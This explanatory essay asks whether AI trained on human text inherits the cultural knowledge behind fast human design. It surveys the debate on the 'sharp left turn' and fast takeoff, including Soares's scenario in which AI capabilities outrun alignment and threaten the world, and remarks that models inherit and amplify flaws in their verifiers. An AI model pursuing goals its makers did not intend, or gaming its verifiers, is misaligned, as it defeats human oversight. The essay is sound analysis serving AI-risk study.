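# Does AI trained on the human written record inherit the knowledge that makes human designers fast?

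## What is claimed, and why accumulated knowledge matters to it

Human engineering produces working designs much faster than natural selection does. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to the first birds, while engineers got from the first powered airplane to a Moon landing in 66 years. Several writers on artificial intelligence treat this difference as a precedent and argue that AI will in turn outpace human design.

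The strength of the precedent depends on why human design is fast. One explanation is that people start from what earlier people worked out. An engineer who designs a bridge does not first have to invent steel or calculus. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a large share of what people have written down, so they may begin with much of the same knowledge. If so, they would share the advantage that made human designers faster than evolution, but that advantage alone could not make them faster than human designers.

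### The outpacing claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He made it in an essay of 23 June 2008, which the forum LessWrong later reopened for discussion in *Seq Rerun Optimization and the Singularity*. The essay relies on the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that can reliably hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car will almost never produce something that drives, so anything that produces working cars is doing a great deal of optimization. Natural selection and human engineers are both optimization processes in this sense.

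Yudkowsky then distinguished the process from its products. Natural selection has produced enormously complex cats, but the process itself (mutate, recombine, reproduce) is simple and has hardly changed, because cats do not redesign it. Biologists divide up the history of life by the rare exceptions, such as the appearance of sex. He saw human history in the same way. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but people make them with the same brain the first farmers had, and writing and the scientific method alter its workings only a little. An AI that could rewrite its own program would have no such fixed part. *What is the Singularity Summit*, a text introducing a conference series, asks, "what happens when Thought designs an optimization process more powerful than Thought?"

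Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a question about returns, asking how much more able a mind becomes when it uses its improvements to improve itself further. He illustrated it with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. For minds, a k below one could mean that an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w), so further self-improvement soon adds almost nothing. A k slightly above one would give roughly exponential growth, like that of the world economy. Yudkowsky argues for a k well above one.

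His main reason is that people could not use the large gains from farming, science and computers to get a larger brain, faster neurons or a better neural algorithm. An AI could make such improvements, so "we should expect an AI's growth curves to be sharply above human growth curves". He also points to the fossil record. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*, so the later improvement did not take ten times as long as the earlier one. He admits that this scale is crude, since the fossils do not show how much cleverer each species was than the last.

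A later version of the claim does not require the AI to rewrite itself. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), written when he ran MIRI, Nate Soares predicts what he calls a sharp left turn. He expects that an AI will at some point become capable enough in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, to threaten the whole world. His model is again the human species. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. On a graph of airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity across the animal kingdom, the arrival of humans appears as a sharp bend. Soares stresses that humans managed this without the understanding or control of their own minds that self-redesign would need.

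Soares sees the danger in the other half of the prediction, that the AI's alignment (its tendency to pursue what its makers intended) will not keep up with its abilities. Selection favored early humans who left more descendants, and their appetites for food and sex served that end. When later humans became able to reason about descendants, they did not adopt the goal, and instead invented condoms. Only the half of the prediction about abilities depends on where human speed came from, and Soares knows of an awkward reply to that half. Perhaps humans pulled away from other animals simply because they invented culture, and nothing that arises inside an existing culture can pull away from humans in the same way. He reports this reply but declines to argue with it, remarking that people who don't believe in a hard problem are sure not to tackle it.

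### Where learning accumulates

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes both evolution and science as a cycle of generating variations, selecting the ones that work better, and building new variations on those. Building on earlier results requires storing them somewhere, and where they are stored matters a lot.

Natural selection stores its results in genes, which change slowly. By the standard formulas Yudkowsky gives, a new mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of ever spreading through the population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the number of individuals. A gene with a 3 percent advantage in a population of half a million therefore has a 6 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, takes about 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. A gene that helps only in combination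 with a second one gives no advantage until the second is common, so selection has to build complicated machinery one layer at a time.

An animal's brain learns far faster than evolution does, sometimes in an afternoon, but what it has learned dies with it, and the next animal starts again from its genes. Beavers build impressive dams, but a beaver doesn't work out how to build one for itself, and it could never work out how to build a beehive.

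Cumulative culture has some of the speed of brains and some of the durability of genes. One person learns something, others copy it, and the next generation starts from there. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* explains that each generation keeps the better modifications and drops the worse ones, so people often inherit more than any single generation could have produced. They inherit a stock of knowledge, which is everything a society has learned and kept in its writing, skills, tools and institutions. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* notes that some of the accumulated changes make things worse or make no difference, and reserves the word "ratchet" for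 the ones that help.

A ratchet seems to need two abilities, accurate copying and invention, and people do not have both from the start. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, asked children between four and six to build the tallest thing they could from plasticine and sticks. Twenty-one built without a model to follow, and another eighty worked in chains of ten, seeing what earlier children in their chain had built. The chains did not produce towers taller than a single child could build, although adults in similar laboratory studies readily surpass what one person can do alone.

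Copying alone already separates children from other primates. In puzzle-box experiments by Dean and colleagues, discussed in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, solutions with several steps spread through groups of children but not through groups of chimpanzees or capuchin monkeys. The children taught, imitated and shared, and the researchers saw none of this in the other animals. The size of this difference is disputed. De Saint-Laurent (2015) argues in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?* that Tomasello's theory understates the social skills of other apes.

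Adults use accumulated knowledge so routinely that they may not notice it. *Culture's building blocks* reports an experiment in which pairs of people built model cars out of LEGO. None of them had to discover by trial and error that all the wheels must roll in the same direction, because people had already learned that over centuries of making carts and carriages.

Accumulated knowledge is easier to notice when the relevant part of it is missing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases of stranded explorers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61 and ran short of food on the way back, at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers learned that nardoo, a local fern, could be made into flour, but not the whole method of preparing it. Badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme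 that breaks down vitamin B1, which is probably why the two men grew weaker and died despite eating plenty of it. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived. John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 ended similarly, but with many more deaths. Its ships carried more than a thousand books, yet its men died in and around King William Island, where Inuit families had raised children for generations.

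These men had normal brains and a great deal of inherited knowledge, but they lacked the knowledge they needed in that place and could not work it out by reasoning in the time they had. We can learn less from their cases about what people could do with no inherited knowledge at all. On that question, *On the Shoulders of Giants*, a forum essay arguing that AI will probably need to take in human knowledge much as people do, cites children who grew up without human company. This evidence is weak. When a reader asked for a well-documented example, the author pointed to Wikipedia's list and admitted to having done little research on how well the cases were documented.

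If much of human ability depends on knowledge held outside any one person's head, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor measure of how much a better brain helps. Yudkowsky discusses this objection at length. Perhaps a species crosses a threshold once, when it becomes able to accumulate knowledge, and most of the gain comes from crossing it. In his toy example, a thousand individuals who pass on 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while a thousand who pass on everything might still lose to a hundred million who pass on 1 percent. Against the threshold idea, he cites the printing press, which only improved an existing kind of transmission, yet the gains that followed seem to have been much larger than those from speech or writing. He also considers the reply that communication and individual intelligence depend on each other, since chimpanzees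 able to copy skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra.

Yudkowsky concludes that humans have probably crossed some thresholds of this sort, but that a species so young can hardly have crossed them all. This seems fair, but it leaves room for another jump without showing that any particular kind of AI will make one. He also wrote it years before anyone had trained an AI on a sizable part of the world's text. The researcher Quintin Pope has since sharpened the objection by arguing that language models already have what culture gave to humans.

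### How a language model takes in text

A language model takes in accumulated knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of its training. Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the procedure in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Developers collect a very large body of text, including encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers with no useful pattern. Given the opening of a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The cat is on the", a well-trained model will give "mat" a high probability and "ysics" a very low one. The training program adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that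 actually comes next. It repeats this across the whole body of text, which in 2023 already meant 2 trillion tokens for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 and 3.6 trillion for Google's PaLM 2.

Nobody enters facts or rules into the model by hand during this process, but some text is hard to predict without information about its subject. The model is better at continuing the sentence "Ethanol boils at" if its numbers somehow encode ethanol's boiling point, and better at continuing a proof if they encode something about how proofs go. Training for prediction therefore tends to give the model part of what the writers knew. It can draw only on the written record, the part of the stock of knowledge that exists as text. The Yandruwandha method for preparing nardoo, for example, was not in any book that Burke and Wills could have packed.

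### The argument in four steps

Put together, the ratchet and pretraining suggest an argument against expecting the precedent to repeat itself. What follows is a reconstruction, since its parts lie scattered across the debate:

1. Human designers beat natural selection largely because they build on accumulated knowledge.
2. Pretraining gives a language model that knowledge.
3. So the model starts level with human designers, not ahead of them.
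4. Any lead over human designers must therefore come from using the stock of knowledge, or extending it, better than they do.

Yudkowsky himself gives step 1 some support. In a 2008 essay, he credits the growing complexity of human artifacts to skills that people pass on through language and writing. In 2013 he put more weight on foresight. An engineer can picture a freely rotating wheel and then build it, whereas evolution has produced one only a handful of times because each intermediate form must be useful. It is still an open question whether knowledge or reasoning did more to make design fast. Step 2 assumes that text carries what designers know, and Franklin's thousand books are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

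A model that had taken in the entire written record would start roughly "level", as step 3 puts it, with civilization as a whole. It would also know about a far wider range of things than any one person, since no engineer knows more than a small part of this accumulated knowledge. How much that range is worth depends on whether the model can use it, for example by applying a result from one field to a problem in another. Step 4 covers that question.

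Yudkowsky could accept all four steps and keep his conclusion. An AI that rewrites its own program to think better would be using accumulated knowledge better than people do, and step 4 sets no limit on how much better. If the argument works, though, the speed of human design is not evidence that an AI will get a comparable jump merely by being the next designer.

Using the stock of human knowledge and extending it are different achievements, though they are easy to confuse in a fluent model. Inheritance means taking in existing human knowledge through training, and extension means adding knowledge that the stock did not contain. A chess-playing model that can reproduce every published opening, with the recommended replies, has inherited a great deal. If it then suggests a move in the Sicilian Defence that appears in no book or database, and the move holds up against strong opposition, it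 has extended what is known about that opening.

A move counts only if it is new to human knowledge, which is a stricter test than being new to the model. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without studying human games. Byrnes explains that it trained with a built-in simulator that could recognize checkmate, which gave it unlimited and perfectly reliable feedback. When such a program discovers an opening that masters have played for a century, it has learned the opening without inheriting it, but has added nothing to human knowledge of chess. Chess players have recorded millions of games, so we can look a move up. Few other fields keep such complete records, and without them it can be hard to tell whether a model's idea is new or only unfamiliar to the reader.

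## The view that AI has already had its jump from culture

Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that humans pulled away from other animals very suddenly, but he denies that this is evidence about AI. He argues that culture removed a kind of waste that AI training never had. His essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes Soares's argument. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave it first prize in a contest, and several long replies followed.

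### What animals lose when they die

Pope starts from the fact that almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain takes billions of small learning steps in a lifetime, but according to Pope, only a slight shift in the species' genes carries over to the next generation.

Culture let humans keep part of that learning. Pope compares this to distillation, in which developers train one AI model on the outputs of another. Children learn from better material than their parents had, and progress sped up enormously once even part of what brains learn could accumulate.

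Pope thinks that ancestral brains improved smoothly as they grew larger or more efficient, and that this mattered little until culture could preserve what they learned. Soares reads the sharp bend in the human record as a sign that general intelligence can arrive abruptly, but Pope thinks that only the means of storing what brains learned came suddenly.

### Working through the estimate

Pope gives a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments, or updates, a second in response to experience. Over a 20-year generation (about 631 million seconds), it makes about 1.26 billion updates, while selection makes one. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of knowledge, that leaves about 126,000 brain updates for each step of selection. Pope rounds this down to say that culture advances about 100,000 times faster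 than biological evolution. Taken literally, the unrounded ratio would make the 66 years between the first powered airplane and the Moon landing equal to roughly 8 million years of selection.

A ratio of updates is not yet a ratio of speeds. To get from one to the other, Pope has to assume that a single brain update adds at least as much useful information as a whole generation of selection. He considers this a cautious assumption, because the brain probably learns by a better method than evolution does. Let N be the number of updates in a generation, f the share of learning that survives, and v the worth of one brain update, measured in generations of selection. Culture is then faster than selection by a factor of N × f × v. With N at 1.26 billion, the factor varies a great deal:

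| Worth of one brain update (v) | 1 in 100 survives | 1 in 10,000 survives | 1 in a million survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation of selection | 12.6 million | 126,000 | 1,260 |
| 1/1,000 of a generation | 12,600 | 126 | 1.3 |
| 1/1,000,000 of a generation | 12.6 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |

Pope's result holds if either number is far off, but not if both are. The value of v is harder to defend. Two updates a second includes every half second spent looking at the same wall, while one generation of selection acts on a whole population and on many genes at once. But one generation changes the frequency of any single gene very little, since even a gene with a 3 percent advantage can take 875 generations to spread. The calculation also counts only one brain. A generation contains many, although most are learning the same things. So the figure of 100,000 is not a measurement, but the arithmetic does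 establish that a culture could lose nearly everything it learns and still far outpace selection.

The share that survives can also change quickly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum essay on how suddenly AI might advance, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability p, the skill passes along a chain of about 1/(1 − p) learners before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. A species that slowly became better at copying could therefore keep its skills for much longer. This supports Pope's argument by giving one way a smooth improvement in brains could produce an abrupt change in culture.

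### Why AI training has no comparable waste

To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, AI developers would have to train models roughly the way evolution produced animals. They would start huge numbers of learners from scratch, let each one take billions of steps, delete them all, make one small change to the design and begin again. If those learners then found a way to pass on what they had learned to their successors, progress would suddenly become much faster.

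Nobody trains AI this way, because it would take far too much computation. The best method known for making a capable model is to put most of the available computation into a single large run. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it did not need many full-sized trials. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run. Researchers have also tried putting one learning loop inside another. One such method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer one, far less than a billion times more. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

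Developers waste some computation when they train each new model from scratch instead of building on the last one. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computation as its predecessor, so reusing the old computation would not help much. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent of what the newest one used (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). If every model uses three times as much, the earlier ones add up to half. Reusing all of that computation would be worthwhile, but the gain would be nowhere near a factor of 100,000.

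Pope therefore says that developers have "already figured out and applied the sharp left turn". His argument does not depend on how much human knowledge a model picks up from text. He could be right even if a model learns rather badly from books, as long as its training does not throw away most of what it learns. His position is therefore easier to defend than the simpler claim that a language model has nothing left to gain from culture because it has trained on the written record.

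### The fast growth that Pope still allows

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, a period in which AI abilities grow very quickly. He describes two ways one could start. AIs could do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out their own new training data. For example, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might run cycles of experiment and analysis much faster than human scientists can.

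The second of these looks much like culture, since each generation of AIs produces training material for the next. Pope still expects a smaller jump than the human one, because he thinks neither process would suddenly produce a learner several orders of magnitude faster than everything before it. He also expects AIs to need new data from any field they master, much as scientific theories get only so far without experiments. Their abilities would then broaden gradually, as their data did.

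These are large concessions if the question is whether AI will outpace human designers. Pope gives no figure for either process, and a tenfold speed-up would be consistent with everything he says. That would be tiny beside his estimate for culture, but it would matter to human engineers, who would be working at a tenth of the pace of their AI competitors. He argues that evidence about such a speed-up should come from AI research, not from the history of our species.

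### Whether lost learning explains the human jump

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, rejects the biology behind this view and calls Pope's version of it between "speculative" and "wrong". Many animals get more than genes from their parents. Young animals imitate adults, mothers pass on hormones and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Ways around the genetic bottleneck have evolved many times, so Kulveit finds it surprising that an enormous gain should have remained for humans alone to make.

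Kulveit supports this with evidence from mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. He takes this as a sign that monkeys could copy a great deal from their parents. If they could, they were not held back by a limited ability to pass knowledge between generations.

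Pope answered that these channels were already carrying about as much as they could. They gave each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide, but they did not make the species improve faster over time. A young beaver that inherits a good dam is better off than one that starts from nothing, but its own offspring will inherit much the same dam. Human culture could keep carrying more, so human ability grew faster over time.

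This is a good distinction, and it fits the experiments in which multi-step solutions spread among children but not among chimpanzees or capuchins. Kulveit was not satisfied, because mirror neurons seem able to carry more than monkeys pass on. Perhaps passing on more was not worthwhile until something else changed. He suggests several possible changes, including easier cooperation, symbolic language, and fire, which reduced the energy people spend on digestion. Language may have let channels that apes already had carry more information, much as a modem at each end lets an ordinary telephone line carry far more data without any change to the wire.

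Pope treats culture as a larger volume of data, whereas Kulveit thinks culture could have depended on one short missing piece. To show the difference, Kulveit imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits gains the power to cast a spell and becomes 50 percent fitter. Such a species could already have had plenty of capacity for copying, and it would still jump suddenly when someone hit on the right string. We can't easily tell from modern humans which kind of change came first, because thousands of generations of culture have reshaped us. Kulveit points out that chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks a hidden surplus of harmlessness in their ancestors explains their origin.

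Pope then narrowed his claim, arguing that wasted learning was necessary for the human jump but that other conditions may have been necessary too. In his view, AI training does not waste learning on that scale, so it lacks a necessary condition. Kulveit objected that this made the claim easier to defend but vaguer. If the energy stored in wood also counts as an untapped resource, then almost any sudden advance can be described as tapping one, and it is no longer clear what AI training supposedly lacks.

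The narrower claim still holds if what humans had been missing was specifically a way to preserve what brains learn. Kulveit raises the possibility that people instead found a short, powerful trick. The claim does little to answer this, because AI might be missing a trick of its own, and Pope's accounting of computation would not reveal it. Kulveit does not conclude that such a trick exists. He thinks nobody understands the human case well enough to draw strong conclusions from it for or against a sudden jump in AI.

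### The second acceleration

Even if Pope is right about early humans, he has explained only one of the accelerations in human history, as a reader called yefreitor argued in an April 2023 comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* at the Effective Altruism Forum. Humans first became much more capable than their relatives. Much later, from the beginning of agriculture onward, complex societies became much more capable than other human groups. Yefreitor suspects that the reason for a second jump once enough modern humans live together has more to do with human intelligence in general than with the mechanism behind the first jump. If so, it makes sense to worry about something similar in AI.

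The timing strengthens the objection. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so about 96 percent of its history came before agriculture. People had language and culture for at least a large part of that time. A single change that let knowledge outlast the people who learned it would not by itself explain why their tools improved so slowly for so long.

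Pope could reasonably answer that farming supported more people, who made more discoveries, and that writing later allowed more of those discoveries to survive. In terms of his calculation, the amount of learning and the share that lasted both kept rising long after culture began. Better technology then fed a still larger population, and the process reinforced itself.

This answer preserves the first half of Pope's argument but somewhat weakens the second. It implies that progress within an existing culture can speed up greatly without another escape from the genetic bottleneck, simply because more minds are at work and their results last longer. AI could add a very large number of workers that copy one another's results exactly. The comparison with farming and writing makes the first human jump look less like an event that could happen only once, though it doesn't show that these AI workers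 would discover much.

### Whether the human jump counts as evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Pope sets an unreasonable standard for learning from history (*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, 2023). Pope gives the example of a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fitted landmines as hubcaps. Their cars sometimes exploded, but Pope says this gives other carmakers no reason to expect explosions, since nobody else will use landmines. Mowshowitz replies that if such a company had dominated the market and built the best cars in the world, we would have learned something worrying about car companies. He adds that two cases nearly always differ somewhere in mechanism, so ignoring the earlier one whenever they do would rule out most reasoning from history.

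He asks us to imagine that civilization had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years to reach its present state, and that people mostly tried to have as many descendants as possible. He argues that we would surely feel calmer about AI in that world than in ours, so what actually happened must be some kind of evidence.

Let G be the hypothesis that general features of learning systems cause sudden jumps, in AI as well as in humans. The human jump supports G only if it was more likely with G than without it. As Pope reads him, Soares needs the jump to be nearly certain if G is true and nearly impossible if G is false. Pope replies that it was nearly certain either way, because releasing so much wasted learning would have caused a jump even if G were false. Someone who initially gave G a 20 percent probability should then stay at 20 percent. If the jump had only a 50 percent chance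 without G, they should move to 33 percent, and if it had a 10 percent chance, to 71 percent.

Mowshowitz accepts that a jump that was bound to happen anyway would be no evidence for G, and he is willing to discuss the underlying mechanisms instead. Pope calls the imagined slow world close to impossible. Kulveit's objection casts doubt on how likely the jump was without G. If many species could pass on learning and only one took off, Pope's mechanism did not make a jump nearly certain, and the human case should be some evidence for G. It is unclear how much, since the condition the other species lacked might have been as peculiar to our ancestors as the one Pope describes.

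Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding. Pope had said that to recreate the human jump, a developer would have to deliberately build an inner learner whose training objective did not mention human values, give it billions of times more power than the process training it, and then leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz asked why any of that should be necessary for AI to go wrong. Pope replied that he was describing only a jump caused in the same way as the human one, and that AI could go wrong in other ways.

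Mowshowitz and Pope disagree more directly about speed. Mowshowitz thinks that AIs doing AI research closely resemble people working out how to teach other people, and that AIs gathering new data resemble people preparing lessons for their children. Pope says these feedback loops could not produce a leap of several factors of ten. Mowshowitz questions this, because he would expect research to accelerate by at least that much if AIs could match a human researcher while running at machine speed in many copies. He also points out that historical periods have been getting shorter. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a takeoff lasting a few years would continue the pattern. But the pattern depends heavily on where one draws the boundaries between periods, and Pope could accept all of these lengths without accepting that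 AI must bring about the next period.

In his reply, Pope puts off discussing the speed of AI research but says more about AIs improving their own data. A model makes many attempts at a task, something picks out the better ones, and developers train the next model on those. This works as long as there is a verifier, meaning anything that reliably tells good outputs from bad ones. The rules of chess always identify the winner of a game, so a chess program can repeat this process for a very long time. Military strategies and scientific theories are harder to judge, and in most fields the scores will eventually stop tracking real quality. Mowshowitz broadly agrees and adds that later models will inherit any flaw in the verifier and probably amplify it. The need for a verifier is a more specific reason to expect limits than anything in the comparison with evolution, and it matters much more in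 some fields than in others.

### What models still throw away

Pope's critics also question whether AI training wastes as little as he says. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, or having it work out something new, and then checking in a new conversation whether it remembers. GPT-4 did not remember, whereas a person usually would. Byrnes similarly objects that the language models of 2023 could not learn on their own the way people and AlphaZero do.

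A commenter on Mowshowitz's response illustrates the point with a theorem. A mathematician who proves one can show it to a colleague, who can then use it without repeating the proof. After a thousand such exchanges, somebody can draw on the work of a thousand people. A language model that proves a theorem loses it when the conversation ends. Later training on a record of the proof makes the model more likely to repeat the same steps, but the commenter says it still can't use the theorem freely in a new setting. His main evidence is the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that "B is A".

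Other readers replied that people have similar trouble. One reader has to practice flash cards in both directions. Another had just read that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but expected that a month later he wouldn't be able to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer was. Models also handle the reversal easily when the original statement is in the text they are given. Developers can preserve what a model works out by training it further on the result or by storing the result where the model can look it up.

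These replies weaken the claim that language models can't accumulate knowledge, but a model can still work something out and lose it when the conversation ends. It is then in much the same position as Pope's animals, except that its makers can choose to keep the result. The lost work is a large hidden reserve of knowledge only if much of it was new. Saving a million conversations that each rediscover something from a textbook would add nothing.

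*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how much a learning process can do before an outside process corrects it. Animals had a lifetime of it. A chatbot has very little if people rate each of its answers during training, while a system that chose its own data and changed its own way of learning would have a great deal. The essay suggests measuring slack by how much unsupervised computation, such as a long chain of written reasoning, happens between rewards. That would at least make Pope's claim testable for each new training method, since he was describing the methods of 2023. One reader doubts that the measurement would end the argument. Pope's side would concede if there turned out to be a lot of slack, but Soares's side would not concede if there were only a little, because they are more concerned with what people can and will do with whatever slack there is.

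## The view that inherited knowledge is a starting point for faster growth

Pope argues that AI training already keeps most of what it learns, so AI can't repeat the jump that humans made when culture began. Even if he is right, two systems that keep equally much of what they learn could still add new knowledge at very different rates. Steven Byrnes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a commenter on Pope's essay have each given a reason to think that AI could go well beyond the knowledge it inherits, though Byrnes doubts that language models are the kind of AI that will do it.

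### What Pope's account omits

Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how an AI that learns like a brain might work, replied to Pope in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Byrnes describes a cycle of generating ideas, selecting the better ones and building on them. He thinks Pope explains only the first part, in which people come up with ideas and pass them on. Language models, like people, exchange far more ideas than other animals do, but this similarity doesn't show whether they can also select the better ideas and build on them.

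An AI that could only generate and transmit ideas would still be useful for keeping up with existing knowledge and adding a little, especially if people selected the good ideas. Without human selection, nonsense would accumulate too, and Byrnes gives the example of misleading AI-generated pictures in image search results. He expects far more from AIs that can also judge ideas and keep building on the good ones. He thinks they could go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt.

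Byrnes also denies that the human jump was a single step from having no science to having some. He imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago and has just come back to look at them. She would be astonished, and he is confident that she would be even more astonished after another 100,000 years. The claim about the next 100,000 years is a forecast, so it can't count as evidence, but her astonishment today is hard to dispute, and it is consistent with yefreitor's objection to Pope.

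### Judging ideas without an experiment

Byrnes's main example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. An AI can now do something similar if its verifier is a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks formal proofs. But people built mathematics over centuries without proof assistants. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know.

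Byrnes therefore distinguishes selection by new evidence from selection by discernment, meaning a sense of which ideas are promising. Natural selection uses only new evidence, because it involves no understanding of the variations being tested. Mathematics without proof assistants relies almost entirely on discernment, and most other research uses both. Byrnes agrees with Pope that teaching oneself requires a way to tell good work from bad, but he thinks this point understates what people do, because their discernment also improves. Someone who spends years on mathematics gets better at telling which ideas are promising, even without correction from an outside authority.

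Discernment also seems to be partly separate from quickness. Byrnes cites the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who wrote that he felt slow and clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas as if at play. Yet Grothendieck rebuilt the foundations of much of modern mathematics. If Byrnes is right, we can't infer much about the quality of a model's judgment from how fast it is or how widely it has read.

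The distinction matters because Pope expects AIs to need new data from any field they master. Byrnes calls it "complete nonsense" to measure how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new datasets and training runs. He compares new evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Researchers have to decide which experiment to run and what its result means, and some make far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. Sometimes they need no new measurements, because the data they want is already in papers that nobody has analyzed properly. Byrnes says this happens all the time in his own neuroscience work.

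A chemist who can rule out 990 of 1,000 candidate compounds by reasoning needs ten experiments instead of 1,000. An AI with better judgment might need only two. It would get results five times faster from the same laboratory, but it would still have to wait for those two experiments. Byrnes gives good reason to think that the need for data limits progress less than Pope suggests, but he doesn't show that the limit disappears.

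Byrnes imagines a cynical audience member objecting that the fields that rely on discernment, such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, are the ones that have made little progress in fifty years. On this view, perhaps people have no general ability to judge ideas, and progress happens only where they can test their ideas against reality. Byrnes grants that there is "a kernel of truth" in this but thinks it goes much too far.

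Mathematics may also be an unusually favorable example. The mathematicians in the building can check one another's proofs, and they usually agree on whether a step follows. Lawyers or economists locked in the same building would produce many new arguments, but they might not agree on which were right. The example shows that people can extend knowledge without new data, though perhaps only where the rules of reasoning are strict.

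### Whether language models have all three

In 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model could generate, select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree, though he added that his information might be out of date. He accepted that a chatbot can often assess whether an idea is plausible. But its judgments lasted only while they were in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In a healthy science, by contrast, the next edition of the textbook omits earlier errors.

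A year later, in an interview in early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his prediction that language models would plateau, because they plainly keep improving in many ways. He said that if he had been made to guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated what they can now do. But he still thought some of their shortcomings were permanent, and he had become more specific about what they can't do. Humans started with no science and invented it without anyone giving them new training data. Byrnes doesn't think millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years would build up new fields of knowledge in the same way.

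His interviewer objected that very little human work involves inventing a field. Someone renovating a house mostly learns things that builders already know, which a model's training data also covers. Byrnes conceded that this broad coverage may let a model do a great deal without ever needing a new concept. He was unwilling to say how much it could do in the economy that way.

Byrnes's doubt concerns where a model keeps its knowledge. Most of it is in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes training a model on text that contains nothing about linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The test is whether the model can answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and develop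 the subject further. Byrnes predicts that it can't, though as far as he knows, nobody has tried the experiment.

The prediction rests on how these models compute. To produce each token, a model passes its text through a fixed stack of layers, and information can only move upward. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Byrnes thinks this chain of concepts is longer than the stack of layers. A student can spend weeks on the early chapters until her brain has changed and they become easy, but a model with fixed weights has to start again at the bottom layer for every token.

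A reader replied that the model can write down its conclusions and read them back. An insight that took every layer to reach could become a simple sentence that the lower layers can use immediately, and further training could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook pages, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass. The reader still found it plausible that one could, and added that the people who developed linear algebra were slow and inefficient, and that AI research may not require many new concepts of that depth. This last point makes Byrnes's argument less important in practice, even if he is right about linear algebra.

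Much of the field seems to be relying on something like this view. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers mostly treat continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as managing what is in the context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, predicts that notes and memory files will make continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both men work for a company that sells language models, so they have inside knowledge but also a commercial reason to be optimistic.

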